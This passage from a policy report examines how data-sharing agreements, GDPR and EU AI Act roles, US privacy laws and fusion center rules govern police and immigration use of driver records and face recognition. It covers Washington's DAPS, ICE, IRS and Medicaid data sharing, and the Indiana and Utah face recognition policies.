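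Article 28, including its audit right, does not normally apply when a hospital gives records to a university for the university's own research, because the university is then a separate controller. The same is true when a licensing agency gives records to a body with its own legal powers. The hospital or agency needs a lawful basis for the transfer, but any right to inspect what happens afterwards has to come from an agreement or another law. American agencies that search DMV records for their own purposes most resemble these separate controllers, so adopting a rule like Article 28 would not by itself let a DMV audit them.

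European law also makes it easier to find a defendant. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, someone who suffers damage can claim compensation from a controller or a processor, including a public body. Where several are responsible for the same damage, each can be liable for the whole amount and recover a share from the others. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. The claimant still has to prove an infringement and actual damage, but does not have to prove how much of the damage each body caused.

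Police work falls under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive. It uses the same roles and requires automated systems to log when somebody consults or discloses a record. The log must make it possible to establish the justification, which is missing from federal queries through Nlets. Britain had the same rule, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the justification requirement. The government argued that people who misuse records are unlikely to log an honest reason, much as the members of Congress doubted that a purpose field would restrain immigration agents.

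British courts have also held the police responsible for examining a model before they use it. In *Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a force using live face recognition had not done enough to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential. The court accepted that this might be understandable, but held that the force could not delegate its equality duty to a supplier. The finding did not depend on anyone having been wrongly arrested.

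### Royal Free and DeepMind

A dispute over hospital records shows how these roles work in practice. In 2015 the Royal Free, a hospital trust in London, began giving records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. Streams applied a fixed formula from the National Health Service to blood test results and did not use an AI model.

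The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken the law. The trust had used far more records to test an app than patients could reasonably have expected, and had not told them properly. The regulator treated the trust as the controller and DeepMind as its processor. The law at the time placed the duties on controllers, so the finding was against the trust alone. The regulator did not fine the trust, but required it to promise improvements and commission an audit.

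Julia Powles and Hal Hodson disputed that division of roles in *Google DeepMind and Healthcare in an Age of Algorithms* (2017), arguing that DeepMind had too much influence over the project to count as a mere processor. If they were right, the regulator had let a company escape responsibility by accepting the label in its contract. But the regulator's view had a practical advantage. Patients had given their information to the hospital, and the hospital could not excuse itself by blaming its technology partner.

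A former patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He relied on the tort of misuse of private information, which does not depend on who the data controller is. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. To sue as one group, the patients had to have the same claim, so the court had to ignore their individual circumstances. It then could not assume that every patient had lost more than trivial privacy, because some records held very little information. The judges did not find that DeepMind had acted properly. Patients could have brought individual claims, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over one patient's file.

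### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the *deployer*, the body that uses a model. The Act classes many police and migration uses of AI as "high-risk". Deployers of these systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act's prohibitions, including one on building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet, have applied since February 2025.

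When police search recorded images for a face, the Act bars them from taking a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the model's output alone. This rule fits the Lipps case closely. Police must also document each search in the police file. They generally need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, except for the initial identification of a suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. West Fargo's search might have qualified for that exemption, but Fargo would still have needed other evidence before seeking an arrest.

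The Act has no separate role for a data holder that neither supplies nor uses the model. Deployers must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can request the documentation of face searches. The Act does not give a licensing agency whose photos the police searched a right to see those logs or that documentation.

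## Data-sharing agreements

If the law gives a data holder no right to inspect what a recipient does with its records, the holder can try to secure that right by contract. A data-sharing agreement can also forbid uses that the DPPA permits, such as looking for people to deport. Washington's licensing department had such an agreement with a branch of ICE, and the branch broke it. Nobody has shown that the agents used an AI model, but a model operator that wanted the same records would have to accept much the same terms.

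### Washington's Driver and Plate Search

Washington's Driver and Plate Search (DAPS) lets approved agencies search the licensing department's records directly, without Nlets. According to Shapiro, in *Washington state cuts off ICE access to data system used for immigration enforcement*, police can reach those records through several systems, but the department controls only DAPS. DAPS allows "wild card" searches, so a user who knows only one letter and one number from a plate can list every plate in the state that contains both, then find each owner's name and address. DAPS does not show photos, Social Security numbers or countries of birth.

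ICE's deportation branch, Enforcement and Removal Operations, searched DAPS more than 100,000 times between 2016 and 2018, according to audit logs cited by the UW Center for Human Rights. After a public outcry in 2018, the Washington State Department of Licensing ended the DAPS contracts of four federal offices, two of them in ICE, and tightened the terms for everyone else. Its *Interagency Data Sharing Agreement for Driver and Vehicle System (DRIVES) Access* (2018), which agencies accepted by clicking an "Agree" button, prohibits using the data to investigate, locate or apprehend people for immigration violations.

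KING 5, a Seattle television station, found that the department had quietly reinstated some of ICE's accounts later in 2018. Migrant Insider's *The Evergreen State Cancels ICE Account*, which carries the station's reporting, puts ICE's searches at about 540 in November 2024 and more than 1,600 in May 2025. The increase warranted questions but did not prove a forbidden purpose, because Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE branch that had signed the agreement, also investigates drug and weapons smuggling.

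After KING 5's first report in July 2025, a state legislator, Sharlett Mena, asked the department what prevented such branches from passing data to the agents who carry out deportations. The answer came from the criminal complaint against a man whom federal agents arrested in Kirkland that August, and whom an immigration judge had ordered removed. The complaint mentioned a query of state licensing records. The department first told KING 5 it had confirmed that "no search was made", but reversed itself a day later, according to KING 5's *'This should have been prevented'* (2025). The department concluded that the query in the complaint had gone through another system, because it had returned a photo. But Homeland Security Investigations had also looked up the man's plate in DAPS two months before his arrest.

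The department ended ICE's access on 27 August 2025. According to the UW Center for Human Rights, officials said that ICE had lied about its use of the database. The department's published statement referred less directly to "immigration officials who are willing to lie to obtain information". The centre reports that the department closed accounts belonging to both the deportation branch and Homeland Security Investigations, but Shapiro reports that the deportation branch had no DAPS accounts and that the two branches appeared to be talking to each other. If so, deportation agents could get data for a prohibited purpose through Homeland Security Investigations, without accounts of their own.

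The department's own system had recorded the search in June, but nobody connected it to immigration enforcement until reporters pointed to the arrest. Closing DAPS accounts also left access through Nlets open. By 11 November 2026, the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (2026) had verified 406 immigration arrests that followed plate searches through Nlets.

### Purpose and named users

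A purpose clause can make a lawful use of data a breach of contract, as the 2018 DAPS terms did with lookups for deportation. Once the department had linked the Kirkland search to the arrest, it had grounds to cut off ICE's access. The clause helps little when the data holder cannot link a search to what it was used for.

The wording also affects what the holder has to prove. The 2018 terms ban immigration use outright. The Washington State Department of Licensing's *Data Licensing Agreement*, a November 2022 template used for bulk copies, bans helping to enforce laws that target residents "solely on the basis of" immigration status, race or religion, among other traits. This ban follows the Keep Washington Working Act. Because of the word "solely", ICE might argue that it was pursuing someone for ignoring a removal order, not for his immigration status.

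Some purpose clauses are so broad that a government agency could hardly break them. The Washington State Department of Licensing's *Contracted Plate Search Data Sharing Agreement* (2025), a sample for another lookup service, lists specific uses such as notifying the owners of towed cars. It also lets a government agency choose "carrying out its official duties" as its purpose. A separate provision bans immigration and other status-based enforcement. Without that ban, the purpose clause would add almost nothing to the limits already in the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act (DPPA).

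Named-user clauses let the holder prove whose account made a search. DAPS users must have individual accounts and may not share them. Each employee signs a declaration with a supervisor, on a form from the Washington State Department of Licensing (2018). Florida has a similar system, DAVID, for searching its driver and vehicle records. A memorandum published by Broward County (2018) requires agencies to review their DAVID users every quarter. They must compare the state's list of users with their own, note new and deactivated accounts, and document that they have monitored use.

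A quarterly review can catch an account that still works after an officer has left. It is much less likely to show that a current officer ran a plate for a colleague in another branch. A named account also doesn't show whether a person or software was using it. The 2018 DAPS terms prohibit "bots" from accessing, retrieving or storing data, and the 2025 sample allows them only with explicit permission. But a ban on bots does not stop an officer from looking up a record by hand and pasting it into an AI tool.

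### Onward transfer and retention

Transfer clauses let a data holder track records after the first recipient shares them. Washington's bulk template requires a written contract with every *subrecipient*, meaning any outside body that receives or has access to the personal information. At least once a year, the recipient must give the department a list of subrecipients, with each one's permitted use, the number of records it obtained, and whether it sends them abroad. The recipient may not sign a confidentiality agreement that would hide this information from the department.

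With such a list, the department can prove that a recipient failed to disclose an organization later found with the records, but someone has to find that organization first. Florida therefore reserves the right to plant *control records*, which contain fictitious information, in the data it supplies. If an advertiser wrote to a driver who did not exist, the department would know that someone had misused the data. The Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles' *Data Exchange Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) would then allow it to make the recipient investigate and report within 15 business days. Control records work best when misuse produces visible contact, such as a letter or call, but a model operator could search the whole copy without contacting the fictitious driver.

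The Florida department relies on recipients to control their customers rather than dealing with those customers directly. New York's records similarly passed through Softech and Arcanum before reaching Aron Leifer. The department can demand copies of the contracts and a list of who received personal information, but the recipient remains responsible for supervising its customers.

Washington's bulk template requires recipients that mix the department's records with other data to mark which information came from the department, for example with metadata. If they cannot trace the source, the department treats any personal information in matching fields as its own for audits, security and breach notices. A recipient therefore gains nothing by losing track of where an address came from. The rule would be particularly useful when a recipient's AI system combines many databases into one profile.

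Retention clauses mainly give the holder a signed promise. Bulk recipients in Washington may keep personal information only as long as they need it for the permitted use or the law requires. They must generally certify deletion within 30 days of a request or the end of the agreement. The certificate does not prove that no copy exists, but if one turns up later, the department can use the false certificate against the recipient. Government agencies that use DAPS follow their own retention schedules, so the department has less control over how long they keep its data.

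### Audits and certifications

The logging clause partly determines what an auditor can check. On DAPS, the department's system records what each account looks up. After a bulk transfer, the recipient must monitor how its staff use the records, but the Washington template lets it choose the method and does not require a log of every search. An auditor might find a sound monitoring policy but be unable to reconstruct a particular search.

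Washington State's legislature made audit rights compulsory in 2021. *RCW 46.22.010 Disclosure and use* requires the department to have a contract before it supplies personal information. The contract must provide for regular audits of permitted use and data security, at no cost to the department. Recipients must also conduct or review audits of their subrecipients. The civil penalty for unauthorised disclosure or use was set in 2021 at up to $20,000 per incident and rises with inflation.

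The statute does not define "regular." The Washington State Department of Licensing publishes its own schedule, which is much stricter for bulk copies than for services that return one record at a time.

| | Florida data exchange | Washington bulk copies | Washington single-record services, including DAPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who audits | A certified public accountant, or a government recipient's own auditor | An independent auditor for security; the department for permitted use | The department |
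| How often | Within the first year, or within 120 days of a request | About every three years | At the department's discretion |
| Usual method | An opinion on the recipient's controls | A formal audit | A questionnaire |
| Who pays | The recipient must supply the audit | The recipient | The recipient |

The lighter treatment of DAPS makes some sense, because each search returns little and the department keeps a log. But a user can make many searches, as ICE did. The department can conduct a formal audit when it sees a significant risk, and the 2018 terms also allowed random audits, but it made too little use of these rights. In 2025, State Senator Rebecca Saldaña complained that Washington relied on the agreement without auditing agencies, and said it was "not practical" to expect good faith from ICE.

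Even a formal audit may miss the use of data for the wrong purpose. Most audits test *controls*, the policies and safeguards meant to prevent misuse, and do only limited checks of individual uses. In the Hillsborough County Clerk of Court and Comptroller's *FLHSMV Data Exchange Agreement Internal Controls and Data Security* (2024), for example, county auditors assessed the security controls that Florida's agreement required for licence data. Such an audit can find weak passwords or untrained staff, but it is unlikely to find an authorised officer who searched for the wrong reason unless the auditor compares searches with case files.

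Making recipients pay for audits saves the holder money and removes one excuse for not auditing, but it can also give the recipient influence over the auditor. Washington lets bulk recipients choose an independent firm for security audits, but Washington or its agent conducts the permitted-use audits. It announces permitted-use audits about six months ahead, which gives a dishonest recipient time to prepare. The 2025 plate search agreement also lets the department investigate without notice, which is a better way to check a specific suspicion.

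Between audits, holders rely on certifications. Florida requires one every year, although an audit can replace it. DAPS agencies must assess themselves and attest annually that they meet the requirements, according to the Washington State Department of Licensing's *Agency Access Request*. A department spokesman told Shapiro that agencies also had to sign a yearly promise not to use DAPS for immigration enforcement, and Homeland Security Investigations had signed one.

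A signed promise is good evidence that an agency knew the rules, though only weak evidence that it followed them. Unlike a query with no stated purpose, the promise might also count as a false representation under the DPPA, but a prosecutor would need to show that the signing official knew it was false.

### Breach notice, suspension and indemnity

Breach notice clauses require recipients to report their own failures. DAPS agencies must report a security breach within 24 hours of discovering it. Florida allows five business days but requires more detail, including the number of records, the staff responsible, any discipline, and whether the recipient told the people affected. If the holder learns of misuse some other way, it may be able to prove that the recipient also broke the reporting rule. But someone still has to discover the misuse, and in the Kirkland case the department heard about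 it from KING 5.

These clauses may not cover harm from a model's wrong outputs. Washington's bulk template defines misuse mainly as access, disclosure or use without the department's written authorisation. A police force that ran an authorised search and arrested the wrong person because of a model's mistake might not have to report it. A DMV that shared its licence photos on similar terms might never hear of any false matches. The template also bars recipients from holding the department liable for errors in its data.

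Suspension works best on a live connection, because the data holder can close the account without the recipient's help. Washington's agreements also forbid a suspended recipient to use records it already has, but when the recipient has a bulk copy, enforcing that ban depends on its cooperation. Suspension affects only the route that the agreement covers, as the Nlets searches showed.

Indemnity clauses determine who pays if the holder suffers a loss or faces a claim. Recipients of Florida's data must cover damage caused by their negligent or wrongful use of it. Federal bodies are exempt, but agree to consider claims under federal laws such as the Federal Tort Claims Act. Florida can also charge recipients other than state agencies up to $25 for each record breached or misused. Misusing 10,000 records could cost $250,000, though a state would probably struggle to collect it from a federal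 agency. The money would go to the department, and the memorandum does not provide for drivers to receive a share.

Washington's bulk template relies partly on insurance. Recipients with records on more than a million people need $100 million in cyber insurance, or $15 million if they take additional precautions. The requirement makes a private company more likely to be able to pay for a large breach. Insurance would have made no difference in the Kirkland case, where the misuse of a single plate search led to an arrest.

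### What the agreements omit about AI

These agreements can stay in force for years after they become outdated. The Washington State Department of Licensing's *Data Licensing Agreement* (2025) with a university transport office ran from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, to October 2025. Its template has no terms specifically about AI models.

The "Data for Training and Testing" section of the August 2025 sample seems to be about training staff rather than AI. It bars recipients from using records "solely for training" without the vehicle owner's written consent. Even if a court applied this to AI, a company that first obtained a record to enforce a parking fine could argue that training was not its sole use.

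General clauses provide some protection. Washington's bulk template, for example, prohibits any use it does not specifically authorise. But a recipient might argue that AI is merely a method of pursuing an authorised purpose, so a new agreement should address four points explicitly.

The first point is whether the recipient may compute face templates. An agreement that supplies photos for "official duties" does not settle this. A DMV could write:

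> The recipient may not compute face templates from the photos, or otherwise use them for face recognition, unless this agreement names the system, the staff who may search it and the purpose.

An agreement should also separate searching records from training a model on them. Washington's bulk template allows internal use for "system maintenance and testing", which a recipient might stretch to cover testing or adjusting a model. Clearer wording would be:

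> The recipient may not use the records to train, adjust or test an AI model, or let anyone else do so, without the department's written permission for that model. Permission to search the records does not include permission to train on them.

Deleting the source records does not settle what happens to data derived from them. Washington's bulk template keeps ownership of "Data" with the department but defines it as information provided to the recipient. A recipient could argue that a face template is something it created. It might then delete the photos, keep the templates and honestly certify that it had deleted what it received. The agreement could prevent this:

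> When the recipient must delete the records, it must also delete everything computed from them that could identify a person, including face templates and scores. It must stop using any model trained on the records unless the department agrees otherwise in writing. It must keep a log of its searches, without the photos, for five years, and certify what it deleted and what it kept.

The logging exception matters because a rule to delete everything would also destroy evidence. Someone who is wrongly arrested may need to prove which photo the police used in their search and when they ran it.

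Older agreements come closest to covering outside model suppliers. A supplier that receives Washington's personal information through an API would seem to be a subrecipient, and the bulk template forbids processing the information outside the United States without approval. But staff might think of the API as software and forget to list the company behind it. An explicit clause would remove the doubt:

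> The recipient may send records to an outside model supplier, including through an API, only if the department has approved that supplier by name. The supplier may use the records only to answer the recipient's requests, may not train on them, and must delete them within 30 days. The recipient must log each request and let the department inspect the log.

A recipient can honour this clause only if its contract with the supplier contains the same promises. The ban on training is probably the hardest of the four to enforce, because a model does not come with a reliable record of all the data its maker trained it on.

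### Computer matching between federal agencies

Amendments passed in 1988 to the Privacy Act of 1974 require federal agencies to have an agreement for *matching programmes*, which are computerised comparisons of records for certain purposes. The agreement must specify the purpose, the legal authority, how long the agencies may keep the records and when they may pass them on. A data integrity board at each agency must approve it. The agreement lasts up to 18 months, with a possible one-year extension, and must give Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, access to the records it needs to check compliance.

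Before an agency cuts someone's benefits because of a match, the amendments generally require it to verify the information independently, notify the person and allow time to contest it, usually 30 days. A similar rule for face recognition would require ICE to verify a match before acting on it.

However, these rules mainly cover matches used to determine eligibility for benefits, recover overpayments or check federal payrolls, and they normally don't cover searches for people to deport. ICE could therefore detain a wrongly matched citizen at once, without the month to object that the citizen might get after a benefits check.

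### Tax addresses for ICE

Tax records have stronger protection under Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code. The section allows the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to give some information to federal officers investigating crimes unrelated to tax. Their request must include the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the law they are enforcing and why the information is relevant. On 7 April 2025, DHS and the Treasury, which oversees the IRS, signed an agreement on how ICE could make such requests. The agreement covered criminal investigations, not civil deportation cases.

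ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. In August 2025 the IRS supplied about 47,000 of them, fewer than 4%. This meant comparing lists, which did not require an AI model.

Immigrant groups challenged the agreement itself. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., refused to block it in May 2025, and an appeals court agreed on 24 February 2026 that the groups were unlikely to win. In a separate case, a taxpayers' group and others challenged what the IRS had done, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted the sharing in November 2025. On 26 February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by disclosing addresses without ensuring that ICE's requests contained the address information the law required.

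These outcomes are compatible because an agreement can restrict requests properly while the agency carrying it out ignores the restriction. About nine-tenths of the disclosures were unlawful. A program that rejected requests with missing or unusable addresses could have prevented many of the unlawful ones. They came to light through a lawsuit, in which an IRS official described the errors in a sworn statement.

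In a third case, Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts had barred ICE earlier that month from using the tax information it had already received. Her order and Kollar-Kotelly's were both in force at the end of February 2026, and the government was appealing Kollar-Kotelly's.

### Medicaid addresses and Palantir

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, involves a longer chain of data holders. States collect information from patients and send it to the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). In June 2025 the Associated Press (AP) revealed that the Trump administration had made CMS give DHS data on enrollees, including people in Washington State. An agreement in July gave ICE access to personal data on 79 million people to look for immigrants' addresses. The AP reported that ICE staff could view the data during office hours until September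 but could not download it.

After twenty states sued, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily stopped DHS on 12 August 2025 from using their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. He found that the government had not properly explained its change of policy. In January 2026 he allowed part of the sharing to resume, letting ICE obtain basic details, such as addresses, phone numbers and immigration status, for people in the country unlawfully. For the states that had sued, his order still protected health information and the data of citizens and lawful permanent residents.

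That same month, 404 Media reported that ICE was using ELITE, a tool made by the data analysis company Palantir. ELITE puts potential deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each person and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. Its sources include the federal health department, to which CMS belongs, and the reports linked this to Medicaid data. Agents can use the scores to start with the addresses most likely to be correct. Such a score can come from a trained AI model or a fixed formula, and with either one, a high score for an old address could send agents to the home of whoever lives there now.

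The court's limits would be difficult to check in such a tool. ICE may use an address from Medicaid for one person but not for another, depending on their immigration status and which state collected the data. To comply, ELITE would need to track the source of each address and keep forbidden data from affecting its scores. Washington's licensing department requires companies that receive its bulk records to track sources. The states that collected the Medicaid data have no comparable agreement with ICE or Palantir, and had to ask a judge to restrict how the data is used.

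## Fusion centers

A data-sharing agreement names one recipient, but in a fusion center, people from several agencies work in the same office. An analyst employed by one agency may search a second agency's records for a detective at a third. The face searches described below, in Indiana, Utah and Ohio, all use an AI model. The main federal rule on shared police intelligence dates from 1980, long before police had such tools. Neither the Maine whistleblower case nor the 2020 leak of fusion center files depends on AI.

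### How a center is set up

States and large cities built fusion centers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when investigators blamed federal agencies for failing to share what they knew. There are now about 80. Under federal law, their goal is to help agencies detect and respond to crime and terrorism. A state or local agency, often the state police, runs each one. DHS and the FBI assign staff to many of them.

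State and local budgets and federal grants pay for the centers. In 2012 a US Senate subcommittee found that DHS could not determine how much it had spent on them since 2003. The department's estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. A funder that cannot trace its money will find it hard to withhold funds from a center that breaks the rules.

Indiana's center belongs to the state police. According to the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Privacy Policy* (2026), its personnel can include state employees, contractors and people on assignment from federal, state or local agencies. An administrator runs the center, enforces its policies and appoints its privacy officer. Agencies that contribute data still own it, and outside agencies need the originator's approval before sharing information they get from the center.

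Ownership partly settles whose law governs a shared record. The Indiana center labels the information it sends out to warn recipients of legal restrictions, including those in the DPPA. A detective who receives a driver's address from the center should therefore know that federal law limits how it can be used. But people working in the same center remain subject to different rules. In a Washington center, the state's ban on helping immigration enforcement would bind a state trooper but not a federal analyst.

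Michael German and Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warned in *What's Wrong with Fusion Centers?* (2007) that this arrangement invites "policy shopping", in which the participants assign a task to whichever agency has the loosest rules. A data holder can guard against this by naming each agency that may use its records, since an agreement with "the center" doesn't specify which agencies' staff it covers.

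### 28 CFR Part 23

The main federal rule for shared police intelligence is Part 23 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers intelligence systems that serve several jurisdictions and receive money under the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, according to *Resources*, a page from the National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center. Centers without that funding can adopt the rule voluntarily. Federal audit guidance calls it the "de facto national standard", but a center that follows it voluntarily can also stop.

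The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allows a system to hold criminal intelligence about a person only if there is *reasonable suspicion* that the person is involved in crime and the information is relevant to that crime. Reasonable suspicion requires enough facts for a trained officer to see a reasonable possibility of involvement in a definable criminal activity. This is a lower standard than the probable cause needed for an arrest. The system may not record someone's political, religious or social views unless they relate directly to the suspected crime.

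According to NCIRC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the center may then share the record only with someone who has a *right to know* and a *need to know*, roughly the legal authority to receive it and a police task that calls for it. The center must also log who received the information, when and why, whereas a federal query through Nlets has no logged reason.

The center must delete or review the record within five years. The record can be kept for up to another five years only if the agency that submitted it determines that the person is still reasonably suspected of current criminal activity. A new address or phone number does not justify keeping it.

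Centers can enter people whom nobody individually suspects in two ways. If a criminal gang is in the database, a center can add its members without showing suspicion about each one. A policy clarification in the Federal Register (1998) also lets centers enter people who do not meet the standard if the information helps to identify a suspect or is relevant to the suspect's crime. The owner of a car that a suspect borrowed might qualify. The record must carry a label making clear that the information does not imply that the person did anything criminal.

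### Why a driver search may fall outside the rule

Part 23 regulates the intelligence file but not most searches. NCIRC explains that a center can search criminal histories, case files and identification systems alongside its intelligence database without making those other sources subject to the rule. The same reasoning applies to a DMV's database.

The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance issued the federal government's model policy on face recognition, the *Face Recognition Policy Template for State, Local, and Tribal Criminal Intelligence*. The template likewise does not treat the submitted photo, the stored photos or the candidate list as criminal intelligence until somebody adds them to an intelligence or investigative file.

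Suppose a detective sends a center a still from a shop's security camera, and an analyst compares it with five million licence photos:

1. The model compares the face with every driver's photo. Part 23 does not apply, although nobody suspects the drivers of anything.
2. The analyst sends back one likely candidate. Part 23 still does not apply, so the center does not have to log this disclosure under that rule.
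3. The detective saves the result in her case file. Investigative case files are outside the rule too.
4. An officer enters the driver as a suspect in a shared intelligence database. Reasonable suspicion is now necessary, and the officer may offer the face match as part of the grounds for it.

This gap has a sensible reason. Police run a face search to find out whom to suspect, so requiring suspicion of everyone in the database would amount to a ban. But the gap leaves the search itself to other law and the center's own policy. The DPPA still lets the DMV ask the center for its list of recipients.

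AI tools that combine sources could also make Part 23 harder to comply with where it does apply. Users must be able to tell when they are looking at criminal intelligence, and NCIRC suggests separate windows, different colours or clear labels. Records also carry codes for the reliability of the source and the content, such as "doubtful". If a language model summarised records from ten databases in one paragraph, an officer might no longer see which sentence came from an intelligence file, or that the file's author had marked it "doubtful".

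### Federal templates and audit guidance

Federal agencies have tried to fill these gaps with model documents. One is a general privacy policy template for fusion centers, which covers oversight, accuracy, sharing, complaints, retention and enforcement. Another, for face recognition, adds a search procedure. Police, fusion center staff and federal officials worked on the face recognition template, with advice from the director of the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group. Both templates are optional, and centers fill in the blanks and drop what does not suit them.

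Under the Bureau of Justice Assistance template, every outside request needs a case or complaint number. A trained examiner compares the candidates with the submitted photo, a second examiner checks the result, and a supervisor approves it before release. The suggested log records the user, the time, the case number, the photo submitted, the information accessed and the justification. In the Lipps case, the Fargo detectives could have used a log like this to correct their mistake about which photo West Fargo had used.

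The template is much less strict about whom police may search for. A center can choose from a list of uses that includes following up tips and finding potential witnesses, so it could adopt the whole procedure and still search for people suspected of nothing. The template also describes face recognition as "akin to a more reliable eye witness". That is hard to reconcile with its repeated warning that a match is only a lead, because officers often arrest people on an eyewitness's identification.

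The justice department and DHS developed the Global Justice Information Sharing Initiative's *Privacy, Civil Rights, and Civil Liberties Audit Guidance* (2015) for state and local intelligence units. It covers checks made after information has been collected and shared. Auditors pick a random sample of intelligence records and check whether, for each one, the agency obtained the information legally, had reasonable suspicion and deleted the record on time. They also sample the dissemination log and check whether each recipient was entitled to the record and had a documented police purpose.

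The guidance recommends a yearly audit. A center's own staff can carry out the first one, and outsiders should take part at least once every three or four years. The guidance encourages centers to publish a summary of the results. It also specifies that the yearly review is not an audit under professional auditing standards.

Such an audit could easily miss a driver search, because the main questions concern files in the intelligence system and most driver searches never produce one. The guidance also lists responses to other agencies' requests, the use of commercial databases, and technology such as licence plate readers as subjects for review, but it gives no questions for them. An auditor who wanted to know why a center had searched the licence photos would have to design that part of the audit.

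### Indiana's face recognition policy

The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center has published its rules for face searches, so readers can compare them with the federal template and with the center's earlier version. The center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026) took effect in February 2026, and its *Face Recognition Policy* (2022) preceded it.

| | Federal template | Indiana, 2022 | Indiana, 2026 |
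| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the requester gives | Contact details and a case or complaint number | Contact details and a lawful reason | Contact details and a lawful reason |
| Grounds for a search | Uses the center picks from a list | Reasonable suspicion of involvement in crime or terrorism | A valid law enforcement purpose |
| Check by a second analyst | Required | Recommended | Recommended if there are likely candidates |
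| Supervisor's approval | Required before release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Random audits | At an interval the center sets | At least yearly, with a record of each audit | At least yearly |
| Sanctions | Suspension, discipline, referral to prosecutors | Suspension, discipline, referral to prosecutors | None listed |

An analyst decides whether to run a search. If a colleague agrees with the result, the analyst does a background check on the candidate before sending the lead to the requester. The policy uses "should" for the colleague's review, so an analyst who skipped it might not have broken a rule. If the analyst finds no likely candidate, the requester learns only that. This protects lookalikes because their photos stay at the center.

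The system logs which user ran each query. The center also promises an audit trail of requests, searches and the information it gave to each person, but the supplier helps keep that trail, so an investigator may need the supplier's cooperation to reconstruct a search. The 2022 policy named the supplier as Vigilant Solutions, while the 2026 policy refers only to "the manufacturer".

The center must remove people "confirmed to be innocent" from the system as soon as it is notified, which is good for their privacy. But the policy allows, and does not require, the center to save search results in the audit log, and it does not make clear whether an innocent person's result would stay there as evidence for a lawsuit.

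The "Enforcement" section of the 2026 policy covers computer security and breach notices. The sanctions are instead in the center's general privacy policy, which applies to all its activities and so presumably to face searches. The administrator can suspend users, seek their demotion or dismissal, or refer them for prosecution. The general policy also requires audits, at least quarterly, of how people use the center's systems, and an annual audit of its intelligence files, which may be unannounced.

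Neither version of the policy names driver's licence photos among the collections the center searches. The 2022 list included police mugshots, the supplier's image file, publicly available images and any collection the center could use by agreement. The 2026 version omits the list, so Indiana drivers cannot tell from it whether the center searches their licence photos. Indiana's Bureau of Motor Vehicles has its own face recognition system. A separate memorandum with the FBI provides for searches of the licence photos in that system, an arrangement a driver could miss even after reading every fusion center policy.

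### Utah's licence photos

Utah's fusion center, the Statewide Information and Analysis Center, searched driver's licence photos. Officials told the Deseret News in *Utah refutes reports of sharing driver's license photos with immigration agents* that the center, not the Driver License Division, ran the state's face recognition system. Both belong to the state's Department of Public Safety, so the data holder and the model operator had the same boss.

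The searches became widely known in July 2019, after Georgetown University researchers obtained records of them and two national newspapers reported that ICE and the FBI were searching state licence databases. Utah officials denied the reports. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah officials deny reports of wholesale ICE and FBI facial recognition sweeps* (2019), department spokeswoman Marissa Cote said that outside agencies could not search the photos directly. She said state staff ran each search, for one person at a time and only with a criminal case number. KSL NewsRadio's *Activists worry about potential abuse of face scans for ICE* reported that federal agencies did not need a warrant or subpoena.

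The Utah Department of Public Safety's briefing *Facial Recognition Program* lists 1,907 requests from law enforcement agencies between October 2015 and November 2017. Federal agencies made 816 of them, or 43%, including 430 from the FBI and 50 from ICE. (Cote gave ICE's total as 49.) ICE averaged about two requests a month, which supports the state's denial that ICE ran bulk searches. But each request compared a face with the photos of every driver in a database of more than five million, so even a few requests could involve nearly every adult in the state.

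Case numbers were also weaker evidence of a search's purpose than officials suggested, since a witness's photo can have one too. Cote said the searches were for suspected criminals, but the Washington Post reported that the center also offered to look for witnesses, victims and bystanders. According to the Deseret News, an intelligence report number could also be enough for an ICE request.

The same briefing gives results from December 2015 onwards, when the center began tracking them:

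| Requesting agency | Matches | No match | Match rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal | 184 | 3,100 | 5.6% |
| Out of state | 15 | 342 | 4.2% |
| Local | 50 | 213 | 19.0% |
| Total | 249 | 3,655 | 6.4% |

These totals are hard to reconcile with the request figures. The table has four times as many federal searches, but only 620 searches for state, local and out-of-state agencies, against 1,091 requests in the earlier count. A longer period could explain the first difference but not the second. The two sets of numbers probably count different things, and the briefing does not explain what, so a legislator could not have worked out from it how often federal agencies used the photos.

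The low match rate is not an error rate, because many of the people federal agencies were looking for had probably never applied for a Utah licence, as the department pointed out. A high match rate would not have shown that the matches were right, either. The department left the requester to confirm the person's identity, and investigating agencies did not report convictions back, so the center could have sent police after the wrong person without ever finding out.

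Utah also issues driving privilege cards to immigrants who lack legal status, and had promised that their information would not be used for deportations. The database stored the cardholders' photos with all the others and did not label them by card type, so staff could not have left them out of a search. Curt Bramble, the Republican senator who sponsored the card, told The Salt Lake Tribune that breaking the promise could ruin the program, though he still wanted police to be able to use the photos to find murderers. Angela Romero, a Democratic representative, objected that the legislature had never approved the searches.

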